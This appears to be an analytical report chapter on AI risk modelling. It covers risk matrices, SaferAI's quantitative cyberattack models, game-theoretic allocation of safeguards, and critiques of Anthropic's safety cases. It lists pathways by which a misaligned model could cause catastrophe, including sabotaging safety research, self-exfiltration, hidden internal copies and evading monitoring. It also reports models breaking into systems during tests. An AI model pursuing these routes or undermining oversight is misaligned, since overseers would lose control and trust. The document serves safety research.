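| Threat | Probability | Loss | Rating | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 70% | £50 million | Amber | £35 million |
| Power cut | 40% | £350 million | Green | £140 million |
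| Attack on a bank | 10% | £650 million | Amber | £65 million |

The power cut has the lowest rating and the highest expected damage. Across these threats, the loss falls by £10 million for each extra percentage point of probability. Any green threat that fits this pattern has an expected damage of at least £125 million, and any amber threat has less. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of green and amber threats in the wrong order, while a coin toss would get half of them right. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that this can happen when probability decreases as impact increases. AI threats often follow this pattern, since petty fraud is common and pandemics are rare.

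Wider bands make the errors less serious. Murray and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues in which the bands span orders of magnitude. If each band covers a factor of ten and the rating adds the two band numbers, a threat rated two steps higher is always larger. But two threats with the same rating can differ almost a hundredfold, so the ratings are far too coarse for dividing a budget. Cox concludes that an organisation cannot use the categories in a matrix to allocate resources effectively.

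### Models that split an attack into steps

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, using the yearly-harm formula from the water utility example. The attacks range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. SaferAI favoured attacks that had been common in the past, so the models do not cover entirely new kinds of attack.

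One of the models covers ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A gang of about ten people, with about $1 million, gets in through a flaw in software that faces the internet. It copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands payment. SaferAI took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' activities into 14 groups, and assumed that the gang must complete every step it included. Without AI, the estimates are:

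| Quantity | Best estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | Separate ranges for the steps |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.3 million to $1.5 million for recovery, plus any ransom |

Multiplying the best estimates gives about $102 million a year. The figure of ten gangs comes from several other estimates. SaferAI started with about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from its makers, and assumed that 200 of them were gangs of the right size. It then assumed that 40% of the gangs attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through software flaws. SaferAI calculated the number of attempts in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200.

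Despite this, the result passes a rough check. If other ransomware criminals earned as much per person, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, reasonably close to a published figure of $813 million for 2024. The check supports the model's estimate of criminal income, but it doesn't cover recovery costs, which make up most of the damage.

SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts how each quantity would change if attackers had AI models that could solve progressively harder hacking tasks. Each expert made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then made them again. This took so much time that the experts covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

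SaferAI compared simulated and human experts on the scenario that both groups had assessed. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. Small differences multiply in a model like this, so the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was in places more than ten times that based on the simulated experts'. The choice of experts therefore affected the results more than many of the differences between threats that such a model is meant to measure.

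In the models, the AI systems of 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and seemed to reduce it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. A flaw in the method may partly explain these reductions. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which removed some very high values and lowered the average.

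SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures but thinks they can help set priorities. That would be reasonable if the errors were similar in every scenario, but ranges that are too narrow cause the largest errors where rare, very large losses contribute most to the average. The rankings are therefore probably least reliable for potential catastrophes. The models also became outdated quickly. Four months after SaferAI published them, Claude Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, one of the two tests the estimates depend on.

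Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art, even though the European code tells developers to use state-of-the-art methods. They also warn that most current models treat their estimates as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose an attack has three steps and gangs succeed at each one 50% of the time on average. Multiplying the three averages gives a 12.5% chance of completing the attack. But if half the gangs are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest succeed 10% of the time, the average chance of completing all three steps is 36.5%. SaferAI reduces this error by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. This is the right question, but it helps only if the expert realises that a gang that has got that far is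 probably skilled.

Even a good model of one threat may not make it comparable with another. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to express companies' cyber and biological thresholds as expected harm. For cyber, they started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then estimated how much harm a model at the level of Mythos Preview would add. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public release would give them. That figure would be 7.5% at the low end of the cybercrime range and 0.75% at the high end, and most of the other inputs are the researchers' own judgements.

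Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biology too limited to produce a figure, so developers cannot use their method to make the comparison they most need, between cyberattacks and pandemics. Their lowest cyber threshold depends on whether a model can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network at least once, rather than on the dollar figures. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and no model from before 2026 had done so.

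### Attackers who switch targets

Step-by-step models come from engineering and were not designed for attackers who look for the weakest defence. Brown and Cox (2011) object in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that terrorists research their options before choosing one. The probability of an attack therefore depends partly on the defences, so changing the defences in response to an estimate makes the estimate out of date. Jackson and colleagues note that Bayesian networks, a common form of risk model, cannot directly represent this feedback.

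The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found evidence of such switching in a 1993 study of international terrorism between 1968 and 1988. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Fortifying embassies reduced attacks in which terrorists seized buildings but increased assassinations in the long run. A security official who counted only hijackings would have overestimated how much the detectors achieved.

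*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes analysing AI oversight as a Stackelberg security game, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker studies it before choosing a target. The following example is a simple game of this type.

Suppose criminals can use a model for ransomware or for payment fraud. Without safeguards, they would cause £100 million of damage a year if they all chose ransomware and £50 million if they all chose fraud. The developer has one unit of effort, such as a team's work for a year. Putting effort x into a threat multiplies its damage by e^−x, so a full unit prevents 63% of the damage and half a unit prevents 39%.

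A planner who expects 90% of attempts to be ransomware would try to minimise:

expected loss = 0.9 × 100e^−x + 0.1 × 50e^−(1−x)

Here x is the share of effort that goes into preventing ransomware, and the rest goes into preventing fraud. The expected loss keeps falling until x reaches 1, so the planner puts all the effort into ransomware and expects to lose £38.1 million. But ransomware would now do only £36.8 million of damage if every criminal chose it, compared with £50 million for fraud. If the criminals gain what their victims lose, they will all switch to fraud, and the actual loss will be £50 million.

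The developer can remove the incentive to switch by making the two crimes equally damaging:

100e^−x = 50e^−(1−x), which gives x = (1 + ln 2) / 2 ≈ 0.847

It should therefore put 84.7% of its effort into ransomware and 15.3% into fraud, which makes the loss £42.9 million whichever crime the criminals choose. Compared with concentrating on ransomware, this plan costs £4.8 million more if the original forecast was right and saves £7.1 million if the criminals switch. It is the better of the two plans if the chance of a complete switch is more than about 40%. Even under this plan, fraud gets only about 15% of the effort, so covering a neglected threat can take much less than an equal share.

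Some threats don't warrant any of the developer's effort. If fraud could never do more than £36.8 million of damage, criminals would still prefer ransomware even after the developer had spent all its effort on stopping ransomware. A short list of priorities can therefore be right even against attackers who switch between threats, provided that the unlisted threats would do less damage than the listed ones still could after safeguards are in place.

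In a 2007 paper on defending against terrorism with limited resources, the political scientist Robert Powell developed the general rule that the defender should minimise what the attacker can gain from the best remaining target. He also analysed defences that protect every target at once, such as intelligence work. In the example, if a unit of effort on checking customers' identities is 70% as effective against each crime as a unit on a specialised safeguard, the developer should put 0.307 of its effort into identity checks and the rest into safeguards against ransomware. This reduces the maximum loss to £40.3 million. With two threats, a general safeguard is worth using if it is more than half as effective as a specialised one, because specialised effort has to be divided between the two threats.

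Defenders often don't know which target an attacker prefers. Vicki Bier, Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson studied this case in *Choosing What to Protect* (2007) and found that the defender's best choice is sometimes to leave a location undefended. They also found that a defender should prefer to make its allocation public, because visible defences influence the attacker's choice. This weakens the worry that publishing safeguards helps criminals, but only for a developer that has divided its effort well, since one that has neglected fraud, for example, gains nothing by revealing the neglect.

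Bier and colleagues also conclude that one central defender does better than several separate ones, because protecting one location makes an attack on the others more likely. AI companies are separate defenders, so if one of them blocks a fraudster who then uses a rival's model, that company's fraud figures improve but the victims may be no better off. Common minimum standards would reduce this problem.

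Some safeguards can't be divided as neatly as the effort in the example. Suppose the developer has a single audit team, which can check for either ransomware or fraud each week and stops everything it checks for. If it always checks for ransomware, criminals can commit £50 million of fraud a year. If it chooses at random each week, with a two-thirds chance of checking for ransomware, either crime has an expected loss of £33.3 million a year. In a security game, the attacker may know these odds but not which crime the team will check for in a particular week.

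### When people who misuse AI would switch

How much switching matters depends on how many attackers do it and how much harm they do afterwards. If a safeguard blocks a certain amount of harm, the share it really prevents is:

share prevented = 1 − (share of attackers who switch × relative harm of the alternative)

A safeguard prevents less harm when the people it blocks can do similar harm another way. If 80% of blocked fraudsters move to another company's model and do 90% as much harm with it, the safeguard prevents only 28% of the harm they would have done. If half of the people who cannot get help with a biological weapon turn to ordinary explosives and do a thousandth as much harm, the safeguard prevents more than 99.9% of the harm. But it might prevent little if they could get the same biological advice from a rival's model.

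Criminals who want money are the most likely to switch to another kind of attack when a safeguard blocks one. Ransomware, payment fraud and data theft can all make money, often using the same stolen passwords and helpers. These criminals can also find gaps in safeguards quickly, because a model refuses within seconds and they can then try a different request, account or model. A well-funded state programme is likely to switch too, since it can afford to study several routes before committing to one.

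Attackers are much less likely to switch between biological weapons and cyberattacks than to change methods within either field, for example from jailbreaking a model to stealing an exempt user's access key. Someone who wants to kill many people would not usually be satisfied with encrypting a hospital's files, and most ransomware gangs have no use for a biological weapon. It would therefore be a mistake to divide effort between the two fields as though attackers moved freely between them, and more useful to expect switching within each.

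Accidents do not adapt to safeguards. An operator who types the wrong chlorine dose will not look for another way to make the mistake after the utility adds a confirmation screen, so expected damage is a suitable guide for accidents. A misaligned model could resemble either case. If it has a bad habit, blocking the habit may be enough, but a model strongly motivated to finish a task may look for another route when one is closed.

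### Choosing without agreed probabilities

When experts cannot agree on how likely attackers are to choose each method, or on whether they will switch methods, planners can use minimax regret. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951, and it does not require probabilities. A plan's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the loss from the best plan for that scenario. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest.

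In the example, the lowest possible loss is £36.8 million if every attempt is ransomware and £18.4 million if every attempt is fraud. The table gives the losses and regrets of three plans in millions of pounds.

| Effort on ransomware and fraud | Loss if all attempts are ransomware | Loss if all attempts are fraud | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 36.8 | 50.0 | 31.6 |
| 0.847 and 0.153 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 24.5 |
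| 0.634 and 0.366 | 53.1 | 34.7 | 16.3 |

Minimax regret selects the plan in the bottom row. That plan gives more effort to fraud, because a developer that ignored fraud would have missed the chance to cut the loss to £18.4 million. The choice is sensible if the mix of attempts is unknown but fixed. It is a poor choice against criminals who see the plan and switch, because they would choose ransomware and do £53.1 million of damage. A planner who expects switching should limit the largest loss instead of the largest regret.

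A manager could also change minimax regret's recommendation by removing options that nobody was going to choose. Suppose the company forbids any plan that puts more than half of the effort into fraud. None of the plans in the table does so, but the rule worsens the best available result against fraud, which reduces the regret for neglecting it. The recommended share for ransomware then rises from 0.634 to 0.771.

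In robust decision making, a method Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts use a computer to calculate how a proposed plan performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it to deal with them, and show decision-makers the trade-offs of each version. Experts who disagree about how likely each future is can still agree on where a plan fails.

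Suppose the developer in the example decides that a loss above £45 million is unacceptable. If all the effort goes into safeguards against ransomware, the loss exceeds this limit when less than 38% of attempts are ransomware. Under the minimax regret plan, it exceeds the limit when more than 56% are. Splitting the effort 0.847 to 0.153 keeps the loss within the limit for any mix of attempts, so this seems the most robust of the three plans.

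The analysts would then vary the other assumptions. If fraud could do £53 million of damage instead of £50 million, and all the criminals chose it, the 0.847 plan would also exceed the limit. That plan depends heavily on the estimate of how much damage fraud can do, though not on a forecast of what criminals will choose. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 would keep the loss within the limit until fraud could do about £55 million of damage, but it would also bring the loss from ransomware to £44.9 million, leaving almost no margin for error.

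The analysts might instead suggest that the developer hold some effort in reserve and assign it after seeing which crime is increasing. This approach suits classifiers because engineers can retrain them quickly. A reserve is much less useful against a pandemic, because the first clear sign of the threat might be the outbreak itself.

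## Whether ruling out listed scenarios shows that a system is safe

Any method of dividing effort among threats starts with a list of them. Developers also use their lists to support a bigger conclusion, that a model is safe enough to use because every scenario on the list is unlikely or blocked. The argument has three premises:

1. If the model caused a catastrophe, it would do so in one of the listed ways.
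2. Each of those ways is unlikely, or safeguards would probably stop it.
3. The risks that remain add up to an acceptable total.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. It is easy to forget that small risks add up. Eight scenarios that each carry a 0.5% risk together carry a risk of almost 4%. Developers can support the second premise with tests, for example by putting a model in situations that encourage it to sabotage its work and counting how often it does. But these tests provide almost no evidence for the first premise, that the list is complete, because a model could pass every one of them and then do harm in a way nobody thought to test.

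### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Nuclear and railway operators wrote them long before AI companies did. Joshua Clymer, Nick Gabrieli, David Krueger and Thomas Larsen adapted the idea to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). In their method, a developer first names the outcomes it considers unacceptable. It then divides the AI system and its surroundings into parts and works out how each part, alone or with others, could cause one of those outcomes.

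"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes four arguments that a developer can combine to show that a system is safe. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls may prevent it from doing so, the model may be trustworthy, or the developer may rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers. These arguments depend to different degrees on a list of scenarios. A model that is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that reliably behaves as intended, is safe even in scenarios that nobody imagined. Controls are more likely to have gaps, because engineers usually build them with particular scenarios in mind.

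Working through a system part by part makes the search for scenarios more thorough, but it cannot show that the search found them all. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators hear a "risk case", in which someone argues that the system is dangerous. Someone looking for a missing scenario is more likely to find one than people who need the list to be complete.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 as the first safety case from a leading AI company to address misalignment. The report took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. Bowman makes the modest claim that its nine pathways to catastrophe are "representative". A representative sample can show roughly how well the safeguards work without including every danger, if the dangers it omits resemble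 those it includes.

### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe:

- doing poor work on safety research, a little at a time and very often;
- sabotaging safety research through a few well-chosen actions;
- hiding flaws in code for later misaligned models to exploit;
- tampering with the training data of later models;
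- copying itself to outside computers and operating there;
- running a hidden, unmonitored copy of itself inside the company;
- undermining research at other large AI developers;
- undermining decisions in major governments.

The February report listed the same eight. The 2025 pilot included a ninth, leaks that sabotage the AI developer, as METR (2025) recorded in its review.

Most of the list concerns Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic explained in February that its models would get many of their most powerful opportunities inside the company first, and that governments accounted for most of the risk outside AI companies. This is a reasonable judgement about where the danger is greatest, but the list leaves out banks, hospitals and power companies. For example, a model that suppressed alarms at thousands of water utilities would not fit any of the eight pathways.

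In February, Anthropic was careful about this. It said it did not think anyone deeply understood the range of possible routes, and it declined to argue that its list was sufficient. It claimed only that these pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk". In August, Anthropic made "Threat modeling is sufficient" one of the main claims in its argument. The claim has a definite role there, because the report divides the risk into parts:

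total risk = risk through the eight pathways + risk through other routes + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment

Most of the report's misalignment section concerns the first part. thezvi explains that Anthropic divides this part further into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, Anthropic considers how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm safeguards would fail to prevent. These categories cover every case, because misalignment is either known or unknown, and either widespread or not. The list of eight pathways may be incomplete, because logic alone cannot rule out a ninth.

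The definitions also depend on the list. Anthropic calls misalignment "severe" if it could contribute to a priority pathway, so a hidden flaw that could cause a disaster in some other way does not count as severe. The company's conclusion that severe, widespread and unknown misalignment is very unlikely therefore does not cover that flaw. thezvi worries more generally that such definitions encourage people to treat the chosen examples as the only threats that matter.

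A developer can also make a list more complete by narrowing its subject. In February, Anthropic's threat model included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Mythos Preview, excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, and the August report also excludes honest mistakes. One argument for excluding them is that a careless model and a scheming one need different safeguards. But someone still has to account for the harm from mistakes before anyone can conclude that the model is safe. thezvi argues that in the events behind the Hugging Face breach, most of the damage was incidental to what the models were trying to do, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. He would count those events as misalignment in a high-stakes setting, but a threat model focused on intentional harm could miss much of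 what happened.

### Scenarios held back from the designers

Machine learning researchers keep some of their data out of training and use it to test the finished model. A model can score well on examples it has seen by memorising them, so only the held-out examples show how it will handle new ones. thezvi applies the same reasoning to threats. A company might list eight dangers and explain how it has dealt with each. This is good evidence about other dangers only if the company did not design its safeguards with those eight in mind. Otherwise the eight are like training examples, and success on them reveals little about how the safeguards would handle an unexpected danger.

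Anthropic's pathways are clearly not held out, since Anthropic monitors for anything that contributes to one of them. It also monitors for more general signs, such as deceiving a user or deliberately sabotaging a task, which could appear on an unlisted pathway too. Its evidence therefore still has some value, but the objection does mean that the safeguards probably perform better on the eight listed pathways than they would on an unlisted one.

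Even a proper held-out test would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose an outside group writes ten scenarios and keeps them secret until the company has finished its safeguards, which then stop all ten. Safeguards that fail in 26% of such scenarios would still stop all ten about one time in twenty (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). For the result to apply to scenarios that nobody has thought of, the ten would also need to resemble them, and there is no good way to check that.

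Unexpected incidents can test whether a safety argument holds beyond the scenarios it lists, and some of the results are discouraging. Anthropic's models broke into systems during cybersecurity tests, and thezvi points out that the company noticed only when the Hugging Face breach prompted it to look. The harm was far from catastrophic, but the company's safety argument relies partly on noticing early attempts before they become serious.

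Outside reviewers can find missing scenarios too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic's staff know the subject as well as anyone and still missed this fairly obvious intermediate case, so claims that other lists are complete deserve some doubt.

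However, reviewers can only find problems that are visible from the information they have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked from the August report alone. Outside reviewers can find flaws in the reasoning this way, but they may miss an omitted route if it depends on which of the company's internal systems a model can reach.

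### Risk from scenarios that nobody listed

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader objection in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, though the views are their own. They examined five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, and argue that companies confuse "We have addressed all the pathways we know of" with "We have addressed all the important pathways to catastrophe." The first claim may well be true, but the companies' evidence does not support the second, which would justify much more confidence.

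Collman and colleagues' clearest example is from Anthropic's policy of March 2025. In it, Anthropic promised a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations represented a substantial amount of risk. It also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments, saying that nobody yet understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a poorly understood threat might be a substantial risk. They would accept an argument that the chance of a catastrophe from persuasion is below some stated percentage, but a lack of understanding doesn't show that.

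They want companies to estimate the total risk, including the chance that they failed to anticipate, detect or contain a dangerous ability. To see why the total matters, suppose that, without safeguards, listed scenarios carry a 1.0% risk of catastrophe over some period and unlisted ones carry 0.2%, and that the safeguards affect only the listed scenarios.

| Listed risk removed | Listed risk left | Unlisted risk | Total | Unlisted share of total |
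|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | 0.20% | 1.20% | 17% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.25% | 80% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.21% | 95% |

Safeguards that remove 95% of the listed risk are clearly worth having, since they cut the total risk by almost four-fifths. Improving them to remove 99% is much less useful. That may take years of work, and although it reduces the remaining listed risk to a fifth, it reduces the remaining total risk by only 16%.

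If the highest acceptable risk is 0.1%, a developer that counts only listed scenarios will conclude at the 95% stage that the risk is well below the limit. The true total is 2.5 times the limit, and it would still be twice the limit if the safeguards against the listed scenarios were perfect. To meet the limit with 95% safeguards, the unlisted risk would have to be no more than 0.05%, so the list would have to cover at least 95% of the original risk. Most people would call 90% the vast majority, but a list that covered only that much would not be enough.

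This calculation depends on the 0.2%, which nobody can measure. If the real figure were 0.02%, the developer would comfortably meet the limit. Collman and colleagues argue that a company should still publish a number, even a guess, and revise it as understanding improves. A guess can create false precision, and a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to guess low. But leaving the number out has the same effect on the total as guessing zero, which is almost certainly wrong, and critics cannot challenge a number the company never published.

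They go too far in warning that covering 99% of the ways into a system may give only a 1% rate of successful defence if the system has learned to exploit unusual gaps. That could be true of a very capable model that deliberately searches for the uncovered 1%, but not of one that misbehaves occasionally and without a plan, because the safeguards would cover most of its attempts.

### Obstacles that several routes share

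The calculation assumes that safeguards do nothing about unlisted scenarios, which is too pessimistic. A good list is built around steps that many routes share, and blocking one can also stop unlisted routes. Anthropic's February report provides some support for this. The table shows how much misbehaviour Anthropic thought each pathway would require from Claude Opus 4.6, and how strongly it thought two obstacles reduced the risk.

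| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Model's lack of inclination | Monitoring and similar checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent poor work on safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden flaws in code | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Tampering with training data | Moderately frequent and complex | Strong | Moderate |
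| Copying itself to outside computers | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hidden copy inside the company | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Undermining government decisions | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Both obstacles apply to every pathway on the list. They would also apply to leaking company secrets, the pathway that Anthropic dropped after 2025, because a model would need some inclination to leak them and would have to avoid getting caught. Leaving leaks off the list may therefore matter little. However, some safeguards against the listed pathways may not stop leaks. Limits on outgoing network traffic can help stop a model from copying its weights, which are very large files, but a damaging secret might fit in one paragraph of an ordinary message.

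In the invented example, if the safeguards remove 95% of the listed risk and half of the unlisted risk, the total falls to 0.15% instead of 0.25%. If they removed 95% of both, it would fall to 0.06% and meet the 0.1% limit. The developer's case therefore depends heavily on how well its safeguards work against unlisted risks. It could investigate this by asking, for each obstacle, what a model would have to do to avoid it, without first choosing a route to catastrophe.

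When the case for safety relies on obstacles shared by every pathway, one mistaken belief can weaken it on all of them at once. Much of the August argument depends on the claim that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without showing it. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The company could then no longer rely on its reasons for dismissing the eight pathways it listed, which would be a bigger problem than having missed a ninth.

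Anthropic partly guards against this by stating when its argument should stop applying. In February, it said the report would be in doubt if reasoning ability jumped sharply, or if a model attempted an unexpected and seriously misaligned action that could raise the risk on one of the pathways. A jump in ability is a useful trigger because staff can notice it without knowing what harm it might lead to.

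Defenders of these reports can also fairly say that no assessment is exhaustive. Engineers cannot list every way an aircraft might crash, and regulators still let aircraft fly. But aviation has an accident record that shows roughly how often unlisted causes occur, and AI developers lack one. Most critics also do not ask for a complete list. Collman and colleagues ask for an allowance for what is missing, and thezvi calls Anthropic's threat modelling useful and necessary but not sufficient for its role in the argument. Anthropic came close to conceding this in its February wording. Its August claim of sufficiency seems harder to defend, especially after models at two companies did things that summer that their developers had not planned for.

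In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but had become less certain of them, so the increase was something like an allowance for scenarios it had not listed. The change was in the right direction, and it shows that the company does not fully trust its own list. thezvi, who leans towards "medium", notes that these labels have no strict definitions. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much risk from unlisted scenarios the increase was meant to cover.

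## How to find and cover threats missing from the list

### Comparing the list with a taxonomy

The easiest way to find gaps in a list of threats is to compare it with a longer one. For AI, the obvious choice is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it from other people's published lists. Their search returned 17,288 articles and reports, of which 43 qualified, and experts later suggested another 31. By March 2026, the team had extracted 1,725 risks from these 74 documents. They sort the risks by cause (whether a human or an AI causes them, whether intentionally, and whether before or after the AI's release) and by effect, in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

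A developer that copies even a good list will probably miss several kinds of harm. Kobie's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that MIT's AI risk repository originally had 23 subdomains, and that the most thorough source document covered only 70% of them. The repository can miss threats too, because it contains only risks that somebody has written about. Just 7% of its sources discuss risks from several AI systems interacting, perhaps because the subject is new rather than because the danger is small.

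Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, used the repository to audit OpenAI's April 2025 framework. They matched each risk that OpenAI prioritises to the 24 subdomains:

| What the framework asks for | Subdomains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Some systematic evaluation | 3 | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous AI capabilities |
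| Some research, but no systematic evaluation | 3 | AI pursuing its own goals; competition between developers |
| Neither | 18 | Fraud; surveillance; concentration of power; multi-agent risks |

Coverage was incomplete even in the top row. The framework calls for tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, but not for tests of help with autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives, which belong to the same subdomain.

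The result is less serious than it sounds, because OpenAI wanted a short list of severe risks, and some of the 18 subdomains, such as toxic content, are unlikely to kill thousands of people. Coggins and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models for bias, false statements and deception, among other things, although the framework did not require this. They object that the framework has no guidelines on safeguards for these risks.

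The score also depends on how finely the taxonomy divides each subject. The repository puts cyberattacks and every kind of weapon in one subdomain but divides discrimination and toxic content into three. If it split the weapons subdomain into cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological, autonomous and explosive weapons, OpenAI's coverage would rise from 3 of 24 (12.5%) to 5 of 30 (17%) without any change in policy. An audit is therefore more useful for identifying specific gaps than for its total score. For example, concentration of power could be catastrophic, and OpenAI's framework has no test for it.

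A threat can also be on the list but lack a good test. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) checked whether popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, measure the dangers in the European Commission's code. Experts labelled 597 questions with the abilities and tendencies each one tests. The language model that agreed best with the experts then classified all 194,955 questions in six benchmarks. It labelled 31 as testing offensive cyber capability, 17 as testing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and none as testing evasion of human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research.

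The choice of benchmarks explains much of this. All six test areas such as general knowledge, reasoning and social bias. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a biosecurity test, although their survey had found OpenAI and Anthropic using it, and they note that companies also commission confidential tests. The zeros are also slightly uncertain, because the experts' sample probably contained no question on self-replication, so we can't tell from it whether the model would have recognised one.

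Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. The 88.2% of questions counted under harmful manipulation include every question that tests for false statements or social bias, and Prandi and colleagues usually count a wrong answer to an exam question as a false statement. An auditor who links tests to threats too loosely will overstate how well the tests cover those threats.

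A weak link between a test and a threat is easier to notice if the test is first linked to a specific harm. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) links 19 public benchmarks to specific harms, then links those harms to the four risks in the European code. It found benchmarks relevant to all four, including loss of control. So public tests for these risks existed by September 2026, even if they were not among the best-known benchmarks.

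Scenarios that a company considered and rejected are the hardest gaps for outsiders to find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) asks companies to publish these too, with dangerous details removed. The team scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, taken mostly from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company scored above 50% for publishing its risk models or for explaining why it excluded a risk. Nine scored zero on having a process to find unknown risks before release, and the other three scored 10% or less.

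These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with good private habits could score poorly. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 policy. Still, the request is reasonable. If a developer publishes its reason for rejecting a scenario, such as "no model can do this yet", outsiders can object when the reason stops being true. A company that fears giving criminals ideas could show the list to a regulator instead.

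### Searching without a list

An audit can find only threats that somebody has already named. In 2023, OpenAI set up a workstream on "unknown unknowns" to look for others. The team that ran the company's risk tests also had to follow new research and cases of misuse, and to argue for new risk categories. Each proposal had to include proposed wording for OpenAI's framework and evidence for and against the change. An internal advisory group assessed it, the company's leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The team reported monthly and could request a faster review if a severe risk developed quickly.

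The design was good because it gave specific people the job of adding to the list. But the 2025 framework dropped the commitment, and Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI a score of zero for finding unknown risks. OpenAI may still do this work, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a promise. The three categories it now tracks most closely were all on the 2023 list in some form, since automated AI research was then part of "model autonomy". OpenAI put newer concerns, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, in its research categories.

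Another method is open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for anything dangerous a model can do. Stelling and colleagues want companies to have both staff and outsiders do this before release, and to state how much time, access and expertise the testers get. Testers may also find that a familiar threat has changed, for instance because a new model can read much longer documents.

Expert workshops are cheaper, but people who talk first tend to settle on the same few scenarios. Participants should therefore write their own lists before any discussion. Comparing separate lists also gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios everyone missed, by a method ecologists use to count fish. If one list has 20 scenarios, another has 15, and 10 appear on both, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The two lists contain 25 different scenarios, so about five are missing. The true number is probably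 higher, because both lists will include the obvious scenarios and omit the strange ones.

Chin describes risks along seven dimensions that could serve as prompts in a workshop, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI system or several are involved, and whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier effect. He classifies a chemical or biological attack as intentional, direct and involving a single system. Changing one answer at a time produces new scenarios. If several systems are involved, AI assistants at neighbouring water plants might each react to a drop in pressure at the other plant and make it worse. If the harm is indirect, a false alarm might convince people that tap water is unsafe and lead them to drink from polluted wells.

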